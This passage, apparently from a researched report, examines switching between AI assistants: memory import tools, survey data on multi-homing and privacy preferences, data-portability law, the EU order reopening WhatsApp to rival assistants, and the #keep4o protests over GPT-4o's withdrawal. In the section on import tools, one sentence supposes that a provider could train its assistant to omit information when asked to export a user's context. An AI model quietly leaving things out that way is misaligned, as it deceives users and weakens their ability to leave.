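Neither import tool moves connected accounts. Nora has to connect her email and calendar again, and the new assistant may not work with every service the old one did. Companies that own popular services have an advantage. Google can connect Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and Maps, and the owner of a messaging app may try to keep rival assistants out, as in the WhatsApp case that the next section covers.

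Nora's habits can't be exported either, but they may not matter much. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says there is little learning curve and that saved context is the main difficulty. That is probably true of the basic skill of asking an assistant for something, but Nora has also learned which of ChatGPT's mistakes to look out for, and she'll have to discover Claude's for herself. Users can also grow attached to a model, and some users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew, felt that nothing could replace it.

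| What Nora could lose | If she moves to Claude | If she moves to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Pasted text, but some personal details may be lost | Pasted text |
| Inferences | Only those ChatGPT can put into words | Only those ChatGPT can put into words |
| Chat history | Stays in her own files | ZIP file, up to 5 GB |
| Connected accounts | She reconnects them | She reconnects them |
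| Habits and attachment | No tool can move them | No tool can move them |

Anthropic and Google have a reason to offer these tools, since both want ChatGPT's users. In *Make the switch* (Sanglaji), a Google product manager acknowledges that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Competition therefore helps make switching easier. But the pasted prompt depends on the old assistant giving a full answer. A provider could train its assistant to leave things out, and Nora would have trouble noticing.

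The move also affects people who never chose either assistant. Nora's files describe her father's illness and her clients' finances. Exporting them doesn't delete the first company's copy, and importing them gives a second company the same information.

### People who already use more than one

Many users have already done part of the work of switching assistants. Zou (2026), of the firm Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel, and all had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users in the United States.

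Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent relied on more than one. Zou counted people as relying on more than one if they named different main assistants for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice. The share ranged from 38 per cent among those who mainly used Gemini to 51 per cent among those who mainly used Claude.

Economists call using several competing services at once multi-homing. It makes exit more credible, because a person who writes letters with ChatGPT but already codes with Claude has a Claude account and some idea of Claude's faults. It also makes exit harder for the company to notice. If she starts writing her letters with Claude too but keeps her free ChatGPT account, OpenAI sees only that she asks fewer questions.

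Some users don't choose their assistant. Only 28 per cent of respondents' paid plans for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, were personal, and an employer or school provided the rest. An employee can use another assistant at home, but the employer decides whether to replace the one at work.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) offers early evidence on the software side, using daily traffic from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where apps can reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. Fradkin looked closely at four popular apps, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, and each used a mix of models. The data are by app, so they can't show whether individual people used several models or each stuck to one. They also exclude use of ChatGPT through its own app.

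Fradkin's study covers models that are now old, but it found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell while use of rival models barely moved. The new model stayed popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored higher on a coding test, with 72.9 per cent against 60.4. Fradkin suggests several possible reasons, including brand, better integration with coding tools and qualities the test missed. Stored memory is an unlikely reason, because developers on OpenRouter can change models without leaving a personal history behind. People may stay with a provider even when leaving is easy, so loyalty to an assistant is not proof of lock-in.

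The same caution applies to figures on how often businesses switch. Only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) takes these figures from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that polled 150 technical leaders in July 2025 and about 500 US decision-makers that November. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its surveys rank first in enterprise spending with 40 per cent, so it has a stake in the idea that customers rarely switch.

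Costa's explanation is that companies add providers without dropping the old ones. In a January 2026 survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, 81 per cent of 100 executives at very large companies said their companies used three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent the year before. The bank JPMorgan built a portal that serves more than 200,000 employees and can switch between outside models, because it planned "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Building the portal in advance made the bank's option to leave a provider credible. Nora could do something similar by keeping a second account and using it often enough for the assistant there to learn something about her.

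### Whether memory makes leaving ever more expensive

Some writers expect leaving an assistant to get harder with every conversation. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) argues that an assistant's usefulness grows faster than its memory, because each new fact can combine with all the earlier ones. Brcic calls this "Network Effect 2.0". The assistant becomes more valuable as it learns more about one person, rather than as more people join, as in an ordinary network effect. According to Brcic, changing assistants would eventually "feel like a cognitive amputation".

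Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025) similarly predicts that users will stay with the company that knows them regardless of its quality or privacy, and that better newcomers will fail as a result. It is an opinion article by Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Neither it nor Brcic's piece offers data. Brcic begins from his own preference for the assistant that knew him longest, and he lists what still needs to be measured, including how long people take to become as productive with a new assistant and whether memory makes them stay.

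Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the opposite. They think people stay with a provider mostly because switching is a hassle that involves tasks like copying records, changing settings and updating payments. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, could do this work and check the results at almost no cost. Agents could also keep a user active on several services at once, so she wouldn't have to choose between them. Only two barriers would remain: context that can't be exported and the need to coordinate with people who refuse to move. This too is theory, and many of the examples are business systems like payroll.

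Coordination is a small problem for Nora because she uses her assistant alone, though it would be a larger one for an office whose staff share projects and instructions inside one assistant. For Nora, the dispute is mostly about context and whether its value keeps growing.

How much time a user loses by switching depends on whether her old assistant still had useful things to learn about her. As a hypothetical example, suppose ChatGPT's knowledge of Nora saves her a little more time each day, reaching six minutes a day after 100 days. If it has then learned everything useful, a new assistant can catch up in 100 days. Until then she loses an average of three minutes a day, or five hours in all, however long she used ChatGPT. But if the savings keep growing at the same pace, the new assistant never catches up, because ChatGPT would have kept learning too.

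| When Nora leaves | If the value of memory levels off after 100 days | If it keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 days | 5 hours in total | 6 minutes every day |
| After 1,000 days | 5 hours in total | 1 hour every day |
| After 1,000 days, importing four-fifths of the value | 12 minutes in total | 12 minutes every day |

Brcic's prediction requires something like the right-hand column. The left-hand column seems more likely for most people, because much of what they tell an assistant repeats what it already knows, and some of the rest goes out of date. In that column, an import tool that transfers four-fifths of the value cuts the loss from five hours to 12 minutes, because the new assistant has less to learn and catches up sooner.

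*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a small hint about the value of extra context. Fifteen participants downloaded their own data from several companies, and AI agents used it to predict what they would buy on Amazon. Each test mixed a person's actual purchases over three months with 40 items from related categories. With a year of Amazon data, the agent's top five picks included at least one real purchase 86.6 per cent of the time. When the agent also had about a year of Google searches and YouTube activity, the figure was 90.0 per cent.

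That is a modest gain for a lot of extra information about someone's life. But the first score left little room for improvement, and predicting purchases is different from knowing how a client likes to be addressed. The experiment better supports another point from Catalini and colleagues, that an ordinary AI agent could use data exports, which can run to gigabytes of files that hardly anyone could read.

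It is less certain that agents will have the chance. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect platforms to defend their position by demanding proof that a human is present. A platform could then turn away an agent Nora sent to collect her records, unless the law treated the agent as Nora herself. An agent that changes her bank and payroll system will also learn a great deal about both, and it could become the service she finds hardest to leave.

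### How bad a provider would have to be

Zou's survey also lets readers compare the cost of switching with some of the reasons for it. Each respondent made six choices, each time picking one of two imaginary subscription plans or neither. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company used them for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used the choices to estimate how much respondents would pay per month to avoid each practice.

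If Nora values her time at $20 an hour, the five hours in the example cost her $100. If a good import tool cut the job to half an hour, the cost would fall to $10. The table shows how long a better provider would take to make up for each cost if she shared the average respondent's views.

| Practice | Value of avoiding it, per month | Months to recover $100 | Months to recover $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
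| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 33.7 | 3.4 |

At the higher switching cost, Nora would need almost three years to benefit from leaving to avoid training, so her provider could introduce it with little risk of losing her. She would also need a rival that didn't adopt the practice later. With a good import tool, she would benefit from leaving within a few months, even if training were her only reason. Import tools may therefore deter small changes more than large ones, which would have driven some people out anyway.

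These values come from hypothetical choices, and people often pay less than they say they would. Only 18 per cent of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, although more than 80 per cent were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote, and users can't leave over a practice they don't know about, even if leaving is easy.

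The value people placed on avoiding human review also rose with the sensitivity of the task, from $9.45 to $15.24 a month. People who confide in an assistant have the most to gain from a provider they trust. They may also have the most context to move, including the personal details that Claude's import tool is liable to drop.

### What the law gives a departing user

Providers can withdraw their export and import tools, but a legal right to take one's data elsewhere, known as data portability, would still apply. The strength of that right depends on where the user lives.

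| Law | Who is covered | Whether inferences count |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whose data a provider handles under consent or a contract | Not for portability, but she can request a copy |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Users of designated services run by "gatekeeper" companies | The text does not settle it |
| EU Data Act | Users of connected devices, and of assistants so far as they work with one | No |
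| California Consumer Privacy Act | Californians, in dealings with larger companies and data traders | Yes for disclosure, less clearly for portability |

In the European Union, Article 20 of the GDPR lets Nora obtain, in a common, machine-readable format, the personal data she has provided to one company and pass it to another. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 counts a person's recorded activity, such as a search history, as data she provided, but not what a company infers from it. Nora's messages are covered, but ChatGPT's conclusion that she worries about money is not. A note that the assistant wrote about her is harder to classify, and the guidance is older than assistants that keep such notes.

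Article 15 separately entitles Nora to a copy of her personal data, including inferences, but not to have that copy sent to a rival. Article 20 requires one company to send data directly to another only where that is technically feasible, and the new company does not have to accept it. The transfer also must not harm other people's rights, which could matter to Nora's father and her clients.

The right to export data is of limited use if the user can't import it into another assistant. As of April 2026, Google's help page listed Gemini's import tool as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces the tool for British users, so the UK exclusion appears to have ended. According to the help page, a user in Lyon couldn't import her conversations into Gemini, even though she had a stronger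 right to export them than most Americans.

The Digital Markets Act goes further for a few companies, called gatekeepers. Article 6(9) requires them to offer free and continuous access to the data that users provide or generate on a designated service. By September 2024 the European Commission had designated seven companies, including Google's owner, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Virtual assistants are one kind of service it can designate. The Act also bars gatekeepers from combining personal data across their main services without consent, which could slow the growth of an assistant's memory at a company that also runs a search engine or a social network. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule.

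The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and mostly concerns data from connected devices, such as cars and heating systems. Those rules cover an assistant only to the extent that it works with such a device, so they would be of little help to Nora with her letters and spreadsheets. The Act's preamble excludes information that a company infers from the data. Its separate rules on switching cloud providers may help some businesses, but they don't clearly cover a consumer's chat subscription.

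In the United States, Skrmetti and Frazier urged state legislatures to require "free and frictionless movement" between AI models. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, imposes similar portability duties on social media companies, but the Act's definition of social media does not cover private conversations with an assistant. California's older privacy law is broad enough to cover a large AI provider. It treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose them on request. But the law's rule on portable formats refers to information obtained from the consumer, so a user might see the inferences without being able to transfer them in a usable form.

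Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that current portability rights mainly serve the companies that hold the data. They propose that each person keep her data in a secure space she controls. Nora could then change assistants by giving a new one permission to read her notes and withdrawing the old one's. This would work very well for her saved memories and chat history. It would not capture a provider's inferences unless the provider had to write them into her space, and the European portability rules do not clearly require that.

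## The European order to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants

Taking their data to a rival assistant helps users only if the rival can still reach them. In October 2025 Meta, WhatsApp's owner, announced a ban on every general-purpose AI assistant in the app except its own, Meta AI. Almost eight months later the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to let the others back in for free.

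### How a messaging app can limit the choice of assistants

A messaging app is worth more to each user when more of the people she knows use it, which is called a network effect. Suppose Inés, who lives in Madrid, messages 50 people on WhatsApp but prefers a rival app that only five of them have. If each person she can reach is worth 1 to her on WhatsApp and 1.2 on the rival, WhatsApp is worth 50 to her and the rival 6. The rival would be worth 60 if all 50 moved together, but nobody moves because whoever goes first would lose most of her contacts.

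Inés also likes to message ChatGPT inside WhatsApp, which is worth another 2 to her. If Meta removes ChatGPT, she will be annoyed, but she would still lose 44 by leaving for the rival app. She could install the rival as a second app, but she can't give up WhatsApp. Meta can therefore decide which assistants she can use there with little risk of losing her, and some people in her position will use Meta AI because it is already on the screen.

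The Commission reasoned similarly. It found that WhatsApp's large user base and strong network effects make it hard for people to switch messengers and for new messengers to enter the market, according to the law firm Steptoe.

Assistants seem to have much weaker network effects of their own. ChatGPT doesn't get better at planning Inés's holiday because her sister uses it too. Other people's use may help her indirectly if the provider learns from their conversations or more companies connect their services to a popular assistant. Steptoe reads the Commission's decision as partly about this, since an assistant that reaches WhatsApp's users early may gain users and data that later rivals can't match. The size of that advantage is unknown, but ChatGPT lost much of its US market share in the year before the boycott, which a strong network effect should have prevented.

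Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market could "tip", meaning that one company gets so far ahead that others can no longer challenge it. If that happened here, the most likely cause would be control over how assistants reach people, because Meta AI could benefit from WhatsApp's network effect without having one of its own.

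### From an open interface to a ban

WhatsApp users can message an AI assistant much as they would a friend. The assistant's provider connects through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface companies use to exchange messages with customers. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, uses the Commission's decision to trace the interface's history. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. An assistant called Luzia joined WhatsApp in April 2023, and Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity followed over the next two years. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the replies these assistants sent to users.

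The new terms, as quoted by the Mobile Ecosystem Forum, barred companies whose "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" offering on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. An airline could presumably still use AI to answer questions about luggage. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw their assistants. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that 50 million people had been using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

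| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bars new assistants at once and gives existing ones three months |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for existing assistants |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its objections and warns of an interim order |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects to the fee as well |
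| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access |
| August 2026 | Meta appeals |
| 20 October 2026 | The Commission publishes the full decision |

The fee ran from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. An assistant that sent Inés ten replies a day would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month for her alone. That is roughly one to two times the price of a ChatGPT subscription, which most users don't pay for. Ribera said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", and these figures make that easy to believe for any assistant people use daily. In May Meta also offered a month of free access while it discussed a settlement with the Commission.

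National authorities in Italy and Brazil moved faster than the Commission. Kirkwood reports that both had secured exemptions from the ban by early February 2026, when the Commission had only warned of an order, and that one complainant contrasted their speed with the Commission's delays.

### What the Commission ordered

EU law allows a company to dominate a market but forbids it to abuse that position. Abuse investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study for the Commission that Kirkwood cites, and the case over Google's shopping service took 14 years including appeals. A company offering a rival assistant could go out of business long before a case ends.

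Interim measures let the Commission act sooner. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) sets out two conditions for them. There must be an infringement "at first sight", and action must be urgently needed because competition is at risk of serious and irreparable harm. The Commission found that Meta had apparently dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023 and had apparently abused that position, first with the ban and then with the fee. It thought the harm would be hard to repair because small companies and newcomers could still challenge the large ones in this market, but might not be able to later.

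The Commission had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. It did not use the Digital Markets Act against Meta, although the company is a gatekeeper under that law. Steptoe explains that none of the Act's listed duties fitted the case. The Act can make WhatsApp connect with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service.

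Meta had five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July, according to t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026).

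The order doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law. The main investigation was still open in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Slaughter and May, Meta's lawyers, say the company filed its appeal at the EU's General Court in August. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it, and there are no reports so far that the court has done so or ruled on the case. Meta has an encouraging precedent. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning, and the Commission later withdrew them.

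### Meta's defence and the Commission's answers

Meta's main argument is that the Commission "incorrectly assumes the WhatsApp Business API is a key distribution channel" for assistants. This is plausible for OpenAI. Even if all 50 million people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp did so every week, they would be about 6 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in early 2026. Inés could install the ChatGPT app in a minute. The argument is weaker for smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which most people would not think to look for in an app store.

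The Commission answered mostly on legal grounds. Since a 1998 judgment known as *Bronner*, a dominant company that built a facility for its own use has generally had to share it only if rivals could not do without it. In February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice dropped that requirement for platforms that a company develops for others to use. Schrepel finds that the WhatsApp decision is the first in which the Commission relied on the Android Auto judgment. Because Meta had built its interface for other businesses and let assistants in, the Commission held that "access does not need to be indispensable". The Commission had to show only that Meta's conduct departed from normal competition and could shut rivals out.

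So the existence of other routes does not defeat the Commission's case, though it affects how much harm the ban could do. Lawyers disagree about how strong this argument is. Steptoe, writing before the full decision was public, expected the final outcome to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. In September the Commission wrote its looser test into new guidelines, but these do not bind the court that will hear the appeal.

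Meta also complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", in a statement reported by the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had argued to the Commission that letting rivals in for a fee gave them real access again.

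The Commission treated the fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". It also noted that the assistants' replies had been free until October 2025, so the order only restores Meta's own earlier terms. That is a good argument for a temporary order but a weaker one for a permanent rule. Carrying millions of messages presumably costs Meta something, and OpenAI can afford to pay a share of it. Schrepel, who compared 108 decisions and judgments on access to dominant companies' facilities, found no earlier Commission order under the same article of EU law that set the price at zero. The decision also doesn't specify what fee would be lawful. A fee low enough for a small assistant to survive might have met both sides' concerns, but working it out would have taken time the Commission thought it didn't have.

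Meta also cited technical pressures as a reason for excluding the assistants. The Commission rejected this reason too, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera said Meta needed no new engineering because it only had to return to what it was doing until January.

Dominant companies also usually argue that a duty to share discourages investment. The Commission answered that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". That is true of WhatsApp, but the owner of the next popular app may decide it is safer never to let rivals in. Its users would then have fewer assistants to choose from, and the looser legal test might not help them, since the Commission applied it because Meta had already opened the interface.

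### Who complained, and who benefited

Inés got ChatGPT back on WhatsApp because Meta's rivals complained to a public authority that could punish Meta for ignoring it. Her own threat to leave WhatsApp would not have worked, because she had no credible exit. The rivals' complaints were effective voice because they led to an order that binds Meta. Inés's freedom to leave Meta AI for another assistant on WhatsApp therefore depended on someone else's voice. The Commission's role for AI assistants was much like the one Frey wanted a constitutional court to play for new jurisdictions.

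The complainants were competitors, and Ribera said that half of them were American AI companies. She presented the order as preserving citizens' choice, and in this case the interests of rivals and users largely coincided, but they will not always. If every leading provider put sponsored content into its answers, none would have much reason to complain about it to the Commission, and Inés would find the same practice wherever she went. Her votes connect her distantly to the Commission, because elected governments nominate its members and the European Parliament approves them. But she had no part in deciding whether to bring this case, and neither did WhatsApp users outside Europe, whose access depended on their own authorities' decisions.

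A company that controls a phone's software can also favour its own assistant. On 16 July the Commission used the Digital Markets Act to require Google to give rival assistants equal access to features of Android phones. It had concluded that Google's control of Android made its own assistant, Gemini, "uniquely placed" to lead on mobile devices. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Google has until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. Until then, a user who prefers another assistant may find it can do less on her phone than Gemini.

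Neither order gives users any say over how an assistant behaves. Meta can still change Meta AI's answers overnight without consulting Inés or explaining why, and OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT. She gains only the ability to choose between them inside WhatsApp. The order does not make Meta remove its assistant from the app for people who never wanted it there, although the Italian investigation began with that complaint, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. It also does little for people who write to a business. Days before the order, Meta released an AI agent that companies can use to answer their customers on WhatsApp, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). If Inés writes to a hotel about a lost booking, the hotel decides which AI system replies.

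## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the users who could not replace it

The European order on WhatsApp helps people who want a rival assistant, but not people who want a particular model that only its provider can supply. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Some users protested, insisting that no other model would do, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. Six months later OpenAI withdrew it again, and did not restore it even though people posted about it more than ever.

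### Two withdrawals

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared from it and old conversations opened in GPT-5. Only customers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build their own software, kept access to it.

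Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a way of working, and others described losing a companion. About a day after the launch, Sam Altman wrote there that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as calling the sudden removal "a mistake". ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, most of whom paid nothing and did not get the model back.

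Even subscribers did not fully regain GPT-4o. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This undid part of the concession for people who valued GPT-4o in those conversations.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for tone. According to OpenAI, "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

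The 0.1 per cent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users, so 0.1 per cent could be as many as 900,000 people a day. The true number was probably lower, since fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a week. But free users could not choose GPT-4o, and 900,000 people would be nearly 2 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 50 million subscribers.

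Organizations had longer to adjust than individual subscribers, who had 15 days from the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks) until 3 April, nine weeks after the announcement.

### Why users protested when they could have left

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first week of the protest, which gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. The sample was all 1,482 English posts with that hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post. People described relying on GPT-4o for practical work in about 13 per cent of the posts, and an emotional bond with it in 27 per cent. One user, who had a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o,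 he's not Rui."

Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private grievances into a public claim of rights. To test this, Lai sorted the posts using three lists of words and phrases. The first was for finding complaints about lost choice and grading them by strength. The second covered the language of rights, such as "democracy" and "consent", and the third covered the language of attachment, such as "grief" and "friend".

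| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Also used rights language | Also used attachment language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied ("suddenly changed") | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit ("can't choose") | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive ("forced") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Across all grades of complaint, rights language appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9 per cent of posts that did not. Attachment language showed no clear difference between the two groups. This fits Lai's idea, but the support is weak because the whole effect comes from 31 posts, 16 of which contained rights language. People who complained explicitly that they couldn't choose were no more likely than anyone else to talk about rights.

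The word lists are another weakness. Lai meant them not to overlap, but the examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent" and those of rights language include "consent", so a single phrase may have put some posts in both groups. The list for lost choice also caught only about a tenth of the posts in which human readers saw such a complaint. Lai describes the result as an association and the estimates as coarse. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28 per cent of the posts, so the sample may reflect the habits of a few people.

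Lai uses Hirschman to explain why these users spoke up. Exit was impractical because ChatGPT was central to their work or study, and the way they understood the companion also ruled it out. A person who believes that Rui exists only in GPT-4o cannot take him to Gemini, and can only press OpenAI to bring the model back. Lai cites the scarcity of posts about moving to other services as support. But users who had happily moved to Claude would have had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so such posts would be scarce even if many users had left.

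"Closed" is also slightly too strong, because anyone could stop paying. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users said they had cancelled, though nobody has published a count. Cancelling could punish OpenAI, but it could bring GPT-4o back only if OpenAI gave in. People who left over OpenAI's military contract a few months later were in a better position because they could switch to Claude.

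Hirschman describes loyalty as attachment to an organization, but many #keep4o users were attached to GPT-4o and furious with OpenAI. While OpenAI offered the model, they had a strong reason to put up with higher prices or unwelcome changes, because nobody else could supply it. Once OpenAI withdrew it, they lost that reason to subscribe, and their threat to cancel became more credible.

### What they asked for

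A much larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), covers both withdrawals. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, published under #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. After discarding those too vague to interpret, Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the remaining 57,419 by topic, by the reasons people gave and by what they demanded.

People made an explicit demand in 27,560 posts, or 48 per cent. One post could contain up to three kinds of demand, so the shares below add up to more than 100 per cent.

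| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain major changes, respond to users and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by switching models mid-conversation | 20.8% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 12.9% |
| Recognize the rights and welfare of users, or of AI | 12.2% |
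| Give notice, time to move and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or release its weights | 3.5% |
| Compensate users or provide other redress | 1.1% |

Wu concludes that the movement was about far more than getting a model back. People made other demands without asking for access in 15,947 posts, and asked only for access in 5,132. But the coding rules did not count a hashtag alone as a demand, so someone who complained about OpenAI's silence and added "#keep4o" was not counted as asking to keep GPT-4o. These counts must therefore understate the demand for access, and they cannot show that people cared more about an explanation than about access.

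The most common demand corresponds to information and discussion, the early steps in Kun's definition of accountability. Hardly anyone asked for compensation, the listed demand closest to a sanction.

Users rarely demanded the weights, but getting them would have changed their position most. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. If OpenAI had released them, people could have left OpenAI and kept using GPT-4o. The API was a poor substitute. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates, and in August 2026 the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

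Reasons for wanting the model were more evenly spread. Among posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its replies, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3 per cent of all interpretable posts were mainly about alternatives.

The study has some of the same limits as Lai's. Its 6,270 accounts belong to people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag, nearly ten times each on average, so it omits users who moved to GPT-5 without complaint. Its classifications are also largely unchecked. Wu has so far checked only the classifications of reasons, comparing them on 200 posts with those of other models and one human reader, and found moderate to good agreement. The classifications of demands have not been checked this way, so the small differences in the table should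 carry little weight.

### Why August succeeded and February failed

Louder protest cannot explain the difference. Wu found that posting reached its highest level around the retirement in February, the protest that failed.

By the logic of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, the difference may lie in how far OpenAI depended on users who would really leave. In August it could not have known how many such users it had. People were angry for several reasons at once. Some had lost a companion and some a working routine. Others had tried GPT-5 just after the launch, when the component that chose which version would answer broke down and, in Altman's words, made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). Bringing GPT-4o back was also fairly easy, since OpenAI was still running it for API customers.

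By January OpenAI had five months of data on who still chose the old model, and it had had time to satisfy many of the people who had complained. Users who needed a few weeks to rebuild a routine had had that time, and some who missed the warmth may have found enough of it in GPT-5.2. The group that remained was smaller, but probably included a high proportion of people who could not accept a substitute. If 900,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $216 million a year, which is more than the boycott plausibly cost but only 0.7 per cent of its revenue target for 2026.

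Schoppa's theory leads to the same conclusion, since he expects protest when a sudden change affects everyone at once. The August withdrawal was close to that, while the February one affected a small group that OpenAI had identified in advance. OpenAI's reversal and second withdrawal had much the same effect as the dictator's gradual increases in the price of water, though nothing suggests that the company planned this. Altman said openly from the start that keeping the model would depend on usage.

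This account is inferred from public events. OpenAI has not published what it knew about cancellations, and worries about the model's safety may also have mattered, although its announcement did not give them as a reason. Still, the August concession was clearly a weak form of accountability. It followed no known procedure, so OpenAI could reverse it when circumstances changed. The protesters mostly had nobody to address except Altman, who had made the decision and received 231 of the 598 replies in Lai's sample.

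### Chinese users who lost their companions

Users in China tried a wider range of channels. On 10 April 2026, five state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules, in force from 15 July, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and bar virtual partners and relatives for minors. They also set requirements for notice before a service ends, copying data and appeals. They do not prescribe how a provider should withdraw a companion, and providers acted differently. Users reported that Doubao shut down user-created characters and did not let people export their conversations, while Qianwen did. Maoxiang, owned by the same company as Doubao, continued operating.

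In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed how people discussed GPT-4o's shutdown on the social network RedNote between 10 April and 10 August. They read 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, chosen to cover the periods before, during and after the shutdown.

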